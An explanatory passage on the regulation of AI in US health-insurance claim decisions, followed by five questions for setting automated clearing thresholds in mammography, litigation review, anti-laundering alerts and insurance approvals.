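President Trump's executive order of December 2025 seeks to override most state laws on AI, and governors and legislators of both parties have resisted, according to WUSF's *Red and blue states alike want to limit AI in insurance* (2026). The National Health Law Program's *Federal AI Policy Threatens Prior Authorization Reform* argues that an executive order cannot override state laws. Congress could, and the administration has asked it to, but Congress has yet to pass any significant law on AI in health care, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026). States have meanwhile continued to regulate AI, and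 Connecticut announced rules for its state employees' health plans in September (Golvala, *CT announces AI regulations for state employee health plans*, 2026).

Insurers and patients also disagree about how claims are refused now. Cigna's chief executive told Congress that AI is "never used for a denial", but patients are suing the company over how it refuses claims. Part of the dispute is about what counts as AI, since a simple fixed rule can also refuse claims in bulk. The US Labor Department accused one claims administrator of refusing claims this way without examining each case, and the company settled by paying into a fund for the patients. A law that covers any automated refusal avoids the dispute over what counts as AI.

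### Questions that set the threshold in any field

The same five questions give quite different answers in each field:

| Question | Mammograms | Litigation documents | Laundering alerts | Insurance approvals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who bears a miss? | The patient | The opposing party | Victims of crime and the public | Mainly the insurer |
| Can anyone reverse it? | Only if the cancer is still treatable | Usually, before the trial ends | Seldom, once the money has moved | Not after treatment, but the main loss is money |
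| Would a later check catch it? | Perhaps the next screening | An elusion test | Perhaps another alert on the same customer | An audit of paid claims |
| Do cases respond to the rule? | No | Little, since the documents already exist | Yes | Somewhat, as doctors learn how to word requests |
| Does anyone see the outcome? | Yes, after years | Yes, within days, as a lawyer's opinion | Rarely | Rarely for approvals, but patients can appeal refusals |

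The first three answers determine how bad a miss is, and therefore where to set the clearing threshold. If a later check would catch half of all misses before they did any harm, the average miss is half as bad, and the threshold can be roughly twice as high.

The answer to the fourth question determines how long a measured error rate stays reliable. If people adapt their cases to the rule, an organisation needs a wider safety margin and has to audit cleared cases for as long as it uses the software. If nobody sees the outcome (the fifth question), those audits may be the only evidence about misses, and they can be no more accurate than the people who read the cases.

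Who should set the threshold also depends on who bears the loss from a missed case. An insurer can choose its own threshold for automatic approvals because it pays for most of the mistakes. A bank or a party to a lawsuit can profit from clearing too many cases, so a banking supervisor or a judge should approve the threshold and see the audit results.
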